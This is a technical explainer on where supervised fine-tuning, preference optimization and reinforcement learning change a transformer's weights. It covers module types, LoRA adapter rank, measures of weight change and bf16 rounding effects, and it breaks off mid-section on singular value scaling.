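# Where alignment training changes a transformer's weights: layers, module types and adapter rank

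## Transformer weight matrices, post-training and low-rank adapters

Large language models go through two phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then uses far less data to turn this text predictor into a model that follows instructions or works through a mathematics problem. Post-training that shapes behaviour in this way is often called alignment training. Both phases adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers in the model's matrices, but post-training changes them only slightly. The size of the change differs from layer to layer and between the two kinds of matrices inside a layer.

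This unevenness matters in practice because many people who post-train a model lack the resources to adjust every weight. They instead train small add-ons, called low-rank adapters, that are attached to some of the matrices. They have to decide which matrices get an adapter and how large each adapter should be. Much of the research below bears on whether measurements of where full training changes the weights are a good guide to these choices.

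### One transformer layer

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for every token in its input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta used as the running example here, the vector has 4,096 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. Each part of the network "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result back. Apart from a normalization step before each read, the stream does no computation of its own.

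A layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. The query, key and value matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much the second token's value counts in the first token's weighted sum of values. The output matrix maps this sum back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices.

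The MLP works on each token separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for Llama-style models, which in plain notation is

MLP(x) = down · [ SiLU(gate · x) ⊙ (up · x) ]

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The gate and up projections each expand the vector from 4,096 entries to 14,336. The gate projection's output, after SiLU, scales the up projection's output, and the down projection reduces the result to 4,096 entries.

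The whole layer, as a path:

stream → query, key, value → mixing across tokens → output → added to stream → gate, up → multiplication → down → added to stream → next layer

So five of the seven matrices read from the stream and two write to it. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) divides them the same way. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) further separates the five that read. The query and key matrices only set the attention weights, while what the value, gate and up matrices read returns to the stream through a later output or down projection. The division between reading and writing also affects training, because a matrix's gradient is a sum of products of its input and the error signal at its output. The stream-side directions of the update therefore come from the activations for a matrix that reads from the stream, and from the error signal for one that writes to it.

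*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the model family, lists 32 layers, 32 attention heads and 8 key/value heads for the 8B model. Each head is 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries wide. Four query heads share each key/value head, so the key and value matrices are only 8 × 128 = 1,024 wide on their output side.

| Matrix | Stream | Input → output | Weights | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
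| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | reads | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8M | 8,192 |
| Key | reads | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2M | 5,120 |
| Value | reads | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2M | 5,120 |
| Output | writes | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8M | 8,192 |
| Gate | reads | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| Up | reads | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| Down | writes | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58.7M | 18,432 |

Attention has about 41.9M weights per layer and the MLP has 176.2M, or about 81% of the layer. The 32 layers together have 6.98B weights, and nearly all of the remaining billion or so are in the token embedding and unembedding, the tables that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into next-token scores at the end. Changes scattered at random over a layer's weights would fall in the MLP about 81% of the time, so a report that "most of the change" happened there does not by itself show that the MLP changed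 disproportionately. The last column of the table is for the discussion of adapters below.

Other models divide their weights differently. The MLP share is about 78% in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, based on the sizes in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and every token passes through only 8 of them. The experts hold about 29.0B of the model's 30.5B parameters. Qwen 3.5 models combine standard attention with a different mechanism, so some of their layers don't have the usual seven matrices.

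In this report, a "layer" means a whole transformer block, attention plus MLP. Some papers use the word for a single matrix, and "MLP layers" often means the MLP matrices in any block.

### SFT, DPO and RLVR

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a good answer. It raises the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but different data, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

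Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to one prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to such preferences and then trains the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with one loss on the language model itself. For each response, take the log of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. With m⁺ for the preferred response's log ratio and m⁻ for the rejected one's, the loss is

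−log σ( β (m⁺ − m⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the responses widens relative to the reference. The constant β governs how strongly the method holds the model near the reference, a constraint that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as implicit in the reference model's presence in the formula.

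Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result. The model attempts each problem, the program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. For example, if two of eight attempts are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal.

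Whatever the method, the result is a second set of weights with the same shapes as the first. The weight delta of a matrix is the difference between the two:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

The starting checkpoint for a delta needs care because developers often run DPO on top of SFT. A delta from the pretrained model to the DPO model is the sum of both stages, and the SFT part can hide the DPO part. Ruscio and Thompson found this in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured what share of the query and key deltas lay along the 50 strongest directions of a layer's input, relative to the share for a randomly oriented delta. The ratio was 2.67 for the DPO stage alone, but 1.70 from base to DPO, almost the same as the 1.71 from base to SFT. The starting checkpoint does not always make such a difference. In Tulu 3, a post-training pipeline built on Llama, the ratio was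 2.08 for the DPO stage alone, 2.18 from base to DPO and 2.17 from base to SFT.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning makes every weight trainable, and the optimizer has to keep a gradient and running statistics for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, avoids most of that cost. It freezes the original matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

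W' = W + (α/r) BA

If W maps vectors of width d_in to vectors of width d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A reduces an input to r numbers, and B expands them to the output width. The weight delta is (α/r)BA. Its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed r because every input passes through those r numbers. LoRA users call r itself the rank.

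Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing before the first training step. After training, a developer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices cut the checkpoint from 350GB to 35MB.

The factor α/r keeps early updates comparable across ranks. BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces, and the expected update to each piece at the first step is the same whatever the rank, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that learning curves for different ranks are therefore almost identical at first. They separate later, when low-rank adapters run out of capacity.

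An adapter costs r(d_in + d_out) parameters per matrix, against d_in × d_out for the matrix itself. The cost grows with the sum of the two widths rather than their product, and this shifts the balance between module types (the roles a matrix can have, such as query or down projection). On Llama-3.1-8B one unit of rank costs 26,624 parameters for the four attention matrices of a layer and 55,296 for the three MLP matrices. At equal rank, then, attention gets about a third of the adapter parameters although it holds a fifth of the weights. Rank 1 on every matrix in every layer comes to 2.6M parameters and rank 256 to 0.67B. (Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3M and 0.70B, and an additional adapter on the unembedding would account for the gap.)

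Before training, the user must choose which module types get adapters, in which layers, and at what rank, because A and B must exist with definite shapes before the first gradient step. A matrix without an adapter keeps its pretrained value throughout training, even if changing it would have helped, and an adapter of rank 8 is limited to eight directions, even if fitting the data requires more. Some methods adjust rank during training, but within limits that the user also sets beforehand. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, makes all three choices in one line of configuration, with rank 256 on all linear matrices in the SFT example and rank 1 on all of them in the GRPO example.

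Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices that could take an adapter, seven in each of its 32 layers, so the same number of adapter parameters can be distributed in very different ways. Rank 16 on every matrix uses 41.9M parameters. The same number allows rank 64 in only eight of the layers, about rank 49 on the attention matrices alone, or about rank 24 on the MLP matrices alone. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, describe a uniform small rank as the usual default but note that it can be suboptimal because modules and layers contribute unevenly to performance. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, partly for simplicity, whereas Thinking Machines Lab got better results when it included the MLP matrices.

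### Where weights moved, where the change matters, where capacity is needed

Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones is enough to show where training moved them. Finding out where the change matters for behaviour requires swapping some trained weights into the original model, or original weights into the trained one, and testing what happens. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the trained weights of single attention heads and MLP neurons into the original model and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's internal response to an instruction this reproduces. They argue that activations alone would not show which weights matter, because a component can appear decisive when it only passes on a signal that other weights produced.

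How far a weight moves in training can be a poor guide to how much the change affects the model. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales each weight's step to roughly the learning rate, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. Direction also matters, because a small change aligned with strong inputs can alter a layer's output more than a large change nearly orthogonal to the inputs.

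The capacity an adapter needs depends on how much information it must store. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that an RL attempt with a single right-or-wrong reward supplies about one bit. Its run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter already has about ten times as many parameters. SFT supplies roughly one bit per token, so a long dataset can fill a small adapter. These are rough upper bounds for the whole model and don't show which matrices should hold the information. That choice may be fairly flexible. Ruscio and Thompson found a consistent pattern in where alignment deltas point, yet adapting any single group of matrices still worked. They conclude that the pattern describes where training puts its updates but doesn't determine which matrices can carry them.

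In a hypothetical example, a shop fine-tunes all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on its customer-service transcripts, which train the model to reply in French and answer questions about 40,000 products. The largest relative weight changes are in the down projections of the last four layers, but restoring the original down projections there has almost no effect on the French or the product answers. The value and output matrices of layers 12 to 15 changed very little, yet restoring their original weights makes the model reply in English again. The shop then trains adapters on the same data. Rank 1 on those value and output matrices is enough for the French, and rank 64 adds nothing. The product answers, however, keep improving as the rank of the MLP adapters in the middle layers rises from 4 to 64, because storing facts about 40,000 products takes more capacity. If the shop had allocated rank in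 proportion to the size of the weight changes, most of it would have gone to the last four layers, where it would have helped neither the French nor the product answers.

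## Measuring where a model's weights changed

Computing a weight delta from checkpoints saved before and after training takes a few lines of code, but interpreting it is harder. Common measures of change can rank the same matrices in different orders, and the number format of the stored weights can hide small changes or exaggerate them.

### From two checkpoints to a table of changes

1. Match each matrix in the trained checkpoint to its counterpart in the original, by name and shape.
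2. Convert both to float32 (a 32-bit number format) and subtract.
3. Compute several measures for each matrix, and record its layer and module type alongside.
4. Aggregate the results by layer and, separately, by module type.

Matching can fail for several reasons. Some files store the query, key and value matrices as one fused matrix, which the user has to split first. Developers who add special tokens for chat often enlarge the embedding table, so its shape no longer matches the original. The order of entries also matters. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shuffled a model's attention heads in a way that left its outputs unchanged. Subtracting the original weights from the shuffled ones would still show a huge delta.

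Float32 matters more for the sums that follow the subtraction than for the subtraction itself. bf16 keeps 8 significant bits (7 stored and one implied), so a running total in bf16 stops growing once it is about 256 times as large as the numbers being added, and a weight matrix has millions of entries. Even a float32 total stops growing after about 16.8 million equal terms if a program adds them one at a time, and one MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 58.7 million entries. Numerical libraries avoid this by summing in blocks, but a hand-written loop should keep its total in float64.

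### Five measures of change

In the formulas below, n is the number of weights in the matrix and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Frobenius norm | ‖ΔW‖ | Total size of the change |
| Share of squared norm | ‖ΔW‖² / sum of ‖ΔW‖² over all matrices | Fraction of the model's whole change that lies in this matrix |
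| Root-mean-square (RMS) change | ‖ΔW‖ / √n | Typical change per weight |
| Relative change | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W(before)‖ | Change compared with the size of the original weights |
| Update sparsity | unchanged weights / n | Fraction of weights that stayed put |

Suppose training moves the attention weights in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by an RMS average of 2.0e-4 and the MLP weights by 1.2e-4. Attention moved much more per weight, but the layer has 41.9M attention weights and 176.2M MLP weights. The norm of the change is therefore 1.30 for attention and 1.59 for the MLP, which gives the MLP about 60% of the squared norm. "Training mostly changed attention" and "training mostly changed the MLP" are both defensible summaries. For attention to account for half of the squared norm, its weights would have to move about 2.05 times as far as the MLP's, because the MLP has 4.2 times as many weights and √4.2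 is about 2.05.

The relative change could be larger in either the attention or the MLP weights, since it also depends on how large the weights were to begin with. If the attention weights had an RMS size of 0.020 and the MLP weights 0.015, the relative changes would be 1.0% and 0.8%. If the MLP weights had an RMS size of 0.010 instead, their relative change would be 1.2%, which is larger than that of the attention weights.

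The share of squared norm suits the question of where most of the change went, as long as the reader also sees each group's share of the weights. RMS change or relative change is better for asking whether a module type changed more than its size would predict. Reporting both kinds of measure takes little extra work and would resolve many apparent disagreements between papers.

Combining measurements across matrices can also mislead. The norm of a whole layer's change is the square root of the sum of its matrices' squared norms, not the sum of their norms. Relative changes can be combined in more than one way. If a key matrix with 4.2M weights changed by 3% and a query matrix with 16.8M weights of the same typical size changed by 1%, the plain average is 2%. Dividing the norm of the combined delta by the norm of the combined weights gives 1.6%, because the larger matrix then counts for more.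 Either figure can be useful, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

### Unchanged weights in bf16

Measuring update sparsity requires a rule for when a weight counts as unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treated two bf16 values as equal if they differed by at most 1e-5, citing the default tolerance of PyTorch's gradient checks as a precedent. A fixed tolerance is a problem because the gap between adjacent bf16 values depends on their magnitude.

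The fixed 1e-5 rule catches every change to a stored bf16 weight above about 0.002 in magnitude, but it can miss changes to smaller weights. Between one power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values, so the spacing doubles at every power of two and exceeds 1e-5 only above about 0.002. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 1.2e-4 apart, so the rule catches any change. Near 0.0005, they are about 3.8e-6 apart, so a weight can move by two steps, or 7.6e-6, and still count as unchanged.

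Zhu and colleagues give the extreme example of a weight that doubles from 1e-6 to 2e-6. It passes through more than a hundred representable values, yet the fixed rule counts it as unchanged. They also describe the opposite error, in which the rule counts 1024.001 and 1024.002 as different although both round to the same bf16 value. This error can't arise between two bf16 checkpoints, because bf16 can't represent either number.

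Their replacement scales the tolerance with the weight. A weight w and its trained value ŵ count as unchanged if

|ŵ − w| ≤ η · max(|w|, |ŵ|), with η = 10⁻³

Two neighbouring bf16 values differ by at least about 0.39% of the larger one, except for the extremely small numbers at the bottom of the format's range. The 0.1% tolerance is smaller than this gap, so on bf16 files the test gives the same answer as checking whether the two values are identical bit for bit. A user with a float32 checkpoint should first round it to bf16 or state that the result applies to a different format. Without rounding, the test would miss float32 changes of up to 0.1%.

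Models can rank differently depending on the rule used to decide whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured their checkpoints at smaller tolerances, and a tolerance of 1e-8 is close to an exact comparison for weights of ordinary size. The checkpoints below all went through preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Unchanged at 1e-8 | Unchanged at 1e-5 |
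| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | 68.1% | 68.5% |

At a tolerance of 1e-5, Eurus-7b-kto looks like the most lightly edited of the four models by a wide margin, but at 1e-8 the Tulu model looks more lightly edited. About a quarter of the Eurus weights changed by between 1e-8 and 1e-5. Nearly all of those weights must be smaller than 0.002 in magnitude, since larger bf16 weights can't change by less than 1e-5. The DeepSeek model's result is nearly the same at both tolerances.

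Even an exact count doesn't show which weights training did not update. In the usual mixed-precision setup, the optimizer updates a float32 master copy of the weights, and the model computes with a copy rounded to bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5B to 7B parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. They attribute this to rounding, because Adam moves a weight by about 3e-6 per step at their learning rate of 3e-6, and bf16 rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

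A weight stored as 0.02 must change by about 6.1e-5, half the distance to the next representable value, before it rounds to that value. That takes about 20 steps of 3e-6 in the same direction, whereas a weight of 0.0005 can round to its next value after one step. A map of changed weights therefore partly shows which weights were small. If a model's MLP weights are smaller than its attention weights, and training changes both by the same small amount, the MLP will show lower sparsity.

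*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) isolates the effect of number format in a reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights changed at each synchronization, but more than 99.4% of the float32 master weights did. In FP16, which stores 10 mantissa bits to bf16's 7, about 2.4% changed. A sparsity figure should therefore specify the format. It should also specify the interval measured, because small changes accumulate in the master copy and eventually cross a rounding boundary. The 99% sparsity that Miahi and Belilovsky found for single steps isn't comparable with a figure measured between a base model and its final checkpoint.

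### Measuring an adapter's change

With LoRA, the weight delta is (α/r)BA, so there is no need to subtract checkpoints. The norms of B and A don't determine the size of this delta, so comparing them across matrices doesn't reliably show which matrices changed most.

For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product as it was:

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A doubles the norm of B and halves the norm of A, but doesn't change the model. *GPart* (2026) points out that the lengths of B's columns or A's rows, and the distances between them, can therefore differ for the same weight delta. After a short run, the norm of A may also mostly reflect its random initial values. Measurements that leave out α/r can't be compared between adapters with different ranks or scaling factors.

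The same objection applies to ranking an adapter's r components by importance, since G can mix them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, how much the product changes when one component is deleted depends on which of the equivalent factorizations the adapter uses, and that the change can be as small as the product's smallest non-zero singular value or arbitrarily large. (The singular values of a matrix are the strengths of its independent directions.) A low score for "component 5" may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

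The norm of BA can be computed without multiplying out BA for every matrix, which saves memory on a large model. The squared norm equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), and both bracketed matrices are only r × r. To compare the directions of two adapters regardless of size, *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses a similarity score that doesn't depend on G. It replaces each factor with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, then measures how much the two spaces overlap.

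### An adapter before and after rounding

Developers commonly merge a trained adapter into the base weights and save the sum in the base model's format. The weight delta in the saved file can then differ greatly from the one that training produced. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured both deltas for an adapter that their company, Abacus.AI, had trained to make NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 a better coding agent.

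Each of Nemotron's 88 layers holds only one kind of component, unlike the layers elsewhere in this report. Eight hold attention, 40 hold Mamba (an alternative to attention that carries a running state along the text) and 40 hold a mixture-of-experts MLP. The rank-32 adapters covered the attention matrices, the Mamba input projections and the shared experts, which process every token. The 512 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer had no adapters. The shares below are therefore fractions of the change in the adapted matrices only, and they can't show where full fine-tuning would have changed the model.

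The table gives the norm of the change in each group, with its share of the squared norm in brackets. The last column shows the same adapter merged into NVIDIA's compressed release of the model, which stores attention and Mamba projections in an 8-bit format and the experts in a 4-bit format called NVFP4.

| Module group | Trained update | After rounding to BF16 | After rounding to the NVFP4 release |
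| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba input projections | 0.0937 (58%) | 0.0301 (52%) | 0.0073 (80%) |
| Shared experts | 0.0742 (36%) | 0.0274 (43%) | 0 (0%) |
| Attention | 0.0293 (6%) | 0.0100 (6%) | 0.0036 (20%) |
| All adapted matrices | 0.1231 | 0.0419 | 0.0082 |

Rounding to BF16 removed about two thirds of the norm of the adapter's change. The adapter had changed 5.09 billion weights by an RMS of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Those weights had an RMS size of about 0.019, and BF16 values near that size are 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so only 2.6% of the weights rounded to a different value. The relative change in the saved model was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

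The surviving change also points in a different direction. Sandha and colleagues treat each delta as one long vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the trained delta and the saved one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For BF16, the cosine was 0.26. Since 34% of the norm survived, only about 9% of the intended change (0.34 × 0.26) remained along the trained direction. Rounding does not reliably preserve the most important updates, because whether a weight moves depends on the size of its update relative to the local spacing. That spacing depends on the size of the original weight, which has little to do with the weight's importance for the task.

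Rounding also shifted the distribution of the squared norm. The shared experts accounted for 36% of it before rounding, 43% in BF16, and 0% in NVFP4, where none of their 4-bit codes changed. Someone who had only the merged files might conclude that the shared experts mattered a lot to this training run or had no part in it, depending on which file they measured.

The company's published NVFP4 model has a third distribution, with 78% of the change in the Mamba input projections, 12% in attention and 10% in the latent projections, which are another set of matrices in the mixture-of-experts layers. Its cosine was 0.12. But this model came from a separate run that trained adapters on the latent projections instead of the shared experts and used four times the learning rate on the 8-bit matrices. The difference from the 52/43/6 split therefore reflects the choice of modules and learning rates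 as well as the storage format.

These measures also did not capture a difference in behaviour between two adapters. The released BF16 adapter was trained with the rounding switched on, so the loss was always computed with the weights that would be saved. A control adapter used the same data and settings but was trained without the rounding. After merging, the two had nearly identical relative change, surviving norm and cosine. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, the released model scored 69.1 and the control 63.5, against 63.3 for the base model under the same test setup. Abacus.AI had picked the released checkpoint partly for its score on tasks from this benchmark, so the gap probably overstates its advantage somewhat. The results also come from a company's account of its own models, and from only one base model.

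Measuring the adapter in float32, before any merge, is the better way to learn where training changed the weights. The merged file is the right one to measure when describing the model that users run. For full fine-tuning, outsiders usually have only the rounded checkpoint, in which very small changes are unreliable.

### Controls

The easiest control is to load the original model, convert it and save it again through the same pipeline, without training it. The delta should be exactly zero. Sandha and colleagues checked that merging an adapter still at zero reproduced the base weights bit for bit.

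A second training run with a different random seed shows how much of a pattern is due to chance. If the down projections hold 41% of the squared norm in one run and 36% in the next, a three-point gap between two module types within either run is little evidence of a real difference. Mukherjee and colleagues compared individual weights across two DPO runs that differed only in the seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, so a random set of that size would contain about 36.7% of the weights changed in the other run, but the actual overlap was 60.5%.

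Zhu and colleagues similarly compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of the 13th layer, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

Both baselines assume that every weight is equally likely to change, so they underestimate how much overlap to expect by chance in bf16 checkpoints. Small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily in any run, and all runs from one base model start with the same small weights. Some of the overlap would therefore appear even if the float32 updates had nothing in common. A stricter baseline would draw random weights similar in size to those that changed.

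Claims about the rank of a weight update need a comparison with noise. A common method of measuring rank counts the singular values above some fraction of the largest. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) applies this method to an SFT update of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. With the cutoff at 1% of the largest singular value, the update looked full-rank, but 95% of its singular values were above the cutoff, almost the same as the 99.6% for random noise. With the cutoff at 10%, the update looked far more concentrated than noise, with 46% of its singular values above the cutoff compared with 96% for noise.

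The last check is whether one checkpoint was actually trained from the other. If two matrices come from unrelated training runs and have the same norm, the norm of their difference is about √2 times as large, a relative change of roughly 141%. Fine-tuning normally produces a tiny fraction of that, so a gross mismatch is easy to spot. If the relative change leaves doubt, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) provides statistical tests of whether two models started from independent random initializations. The tests still work after long fine-tuning, and one version, which compares internal activations, works even if someone has deliberately rearranged the weights.

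Such a test won't catch the more likely mistake of subtracting the pretrained model when DPO started from the SFT model, because the pretrained, SFT and DPO models all share an initialization. Developers usually document the starting checkpoint. If they don't, a user can compute the delta from each candidate, and the candidate with the smallest relative change is the most plausible parent.

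## Where supervised fine-tuning changes the weights

Measurements consistently show that supervised fine-tuning usually changes the weights of late layers more than those of early ones. There is less evidence on how the changes differ between module types, and some reason to doubt that the layers that change most are responsible for the improvement in a model's scores.

### Size by depth and module type

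In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets. Four of the models are English, four Chinese and four Japanese. The datasets are all in English and cover general instructions, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks such as reading comprehension. The researchers trained each model with both full fine-tuning and LoRA on 1,000 examples from each dataset, and also trained three of the models on 20,000. Of the 1,070 runs, 1,059 finished. They evaluated the models on twelve benchmarks but report mainly on ten of the models, because evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

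Harada and colleagues found that the weights changed more towards the late layers. They don't define the norm they used, so the curve could show absolute or relative change, and they don't separate attention from MLP weights. Their runs were also short. Each took about 310 optimizer steps (ten passes over 1,000 examples at a batch size of 32), far fewer than a developer would normally use to post-train a model for release.

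Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured published checkpoints instead: Mistral-7B and the OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B parameters, each before and after SFT. For every layer they computed

change = √( ‖ΔQ‖² + ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔV‖² + ‖ΔO‖² )

where the four terms are the weight deltas of the query, key, value and output matrices. This is an absolute norm over attention only, and it too was markedly higher in the last layers. The layers of one model have the same matrix shapes, so a late layer doesn't score higher by having more weights. It could score higher by having larger ones. If the last layer's attention weights are 1.5 times as large as a middle layer's and also move 1.5 times as far, the relative change is the same in both.

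Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers change most because they are closest to the loss. That could make their gradients larger, but Adam removes most differences in gradient size. Larger gradients are therefore not enough to explain the pattern without another factor, such as late-layer gradients that keep the same sign from step to step.

Their activation measurements also show more change in later layers. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity score between the base and SFT models' internal representations stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then falls to about 0.94 in the last layer. This is weaker evidence about where the weights changed, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. The representation at layer 60 reflects weight changes in all earlier layers, so the two models' representations could differ more with depth even if every layer's weights had changed by the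 same amount.

Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. In all three, MLP weights changed substantially more on average than attention weights. If these are averages per weight, the gap isn't due to the MLP having more weights. But Meta's instruction-tuned models went through preference training as well as SFT, so the measured changes combine the effects of several stages. Sun and colleagues take the result as support for their view that instruction-following depends more on MLP neurons than on attention. Their weight-patching experiments are better evidence for that view, because the size of a change doesn't show what it does.

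Comparing sizes this way makes sense for SFT because it changes most of the stored weights. Reinforcement learning often leaves most of them unchanged, as the next section describes.

### The correlation at 0.6 of the depth

Harada and colleagues also correlated the size of the weight change at each relative depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, with the overall gain in accuracy. The correlation was highest at about 0.6, or around layer 19 of a 32-layer model, and lower in the late layers, where the weights changed most. The relationship at that depth was still clear when they plotted each model separately, so differences between models don't account for all of it. The size of the change also agreed most closely across models in the middle layers.

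The choice of dataset affects both how much the middle layers change and how much scores improve, so the correlation between them doesn't show that changing the middle layers causes the gain. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction sets, usually raised scores, while the FLAN collection of older tasks lowered most of them. If training on general instructions also changes the middle layers more, the correlation would appear even if the useful changes were in other layers. Harada and colleagues also found larger gains when the base model already assigned high probability to the training text, which could easily affect the size of the weight changes too.

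A correlation also can't show the effect of a change that is the same in every run. Suppose four runs all change the last layer by 2.0 and change a layer 60% of the way through the model by 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while accuracy rises by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. The middle layer's change correlates perfectly with the gain, while the last layer's change can't correlate with anything because it never varies. But the last layer's change may make the model state its answer in the form the benchmark expects, in which case restoring that layer's original weights would remove the gain in all four runs.

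The location of the peak is also uncertain. A run that greatly changes layer 19's weights probably also greatly changes those of layers 17 and 21, so the correlation can't distinguish neighbouring layers.

Harada and colleagues also found evidence for 0.6. They estimated how many dimensions the representations of 9,974 training prompts occupy at each layer. In the first half of the network, the estimates were nearly the same before and after SFT. From about 0.6 through to the output, SFT raised them. One model, Yi1.5-9B, was an exception. The rise coincides with the correlation peak, which is suggestive, but this is an activation measurement with the same weakness as the one from OLMo2-32B. Changes in earlier layers could produce a difference that only becomes visible at 0.6.

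A direct test would restore the original weights of layers 17 to 21 in a trained model, then do the same for five layers elsewhere, and compare the drops in accuracy. The results would need some care to interpret, because the remaining layers have adapted to the trained weights being replaced. The opposite experiment, training only the middle layers, is more relevant to adapters and appears later in the discussion of which layers to train.

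In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a causal comparison. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how far each layer's attention patterns had shifted. Separately, they estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the right answer, by approximating the effect of replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt. Components on the top 400 connections were enough to keep at least 90% of the original performance. Replacing the signals on the selected connections reduced performance much more than replacing those on the same number of random connections.

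The layers that held these components were largely unrelated to the layers whose representations had changed most. This fits the idea that the size of a change is a poor guide to its usefulness, with two reservations. Li and colleagues tracked activations rather than weight deltas. Their method also identifies the components that do the task in the fine-tuned model, which may have mattered just as much before fine-tuning and so needn't be responsible for SFT's effect.

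### Uniform scaling of singular values

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V and U are two sets of perpendicular directions, one for the matrix's inputs and one for its outputs, and each direction in one set is paired with one in the other. Σ contains the singular values, which give the strength of each pair. A delta could strengthen only a few pairs. To test this, He and Cao divided each singular value after training by its value before training.

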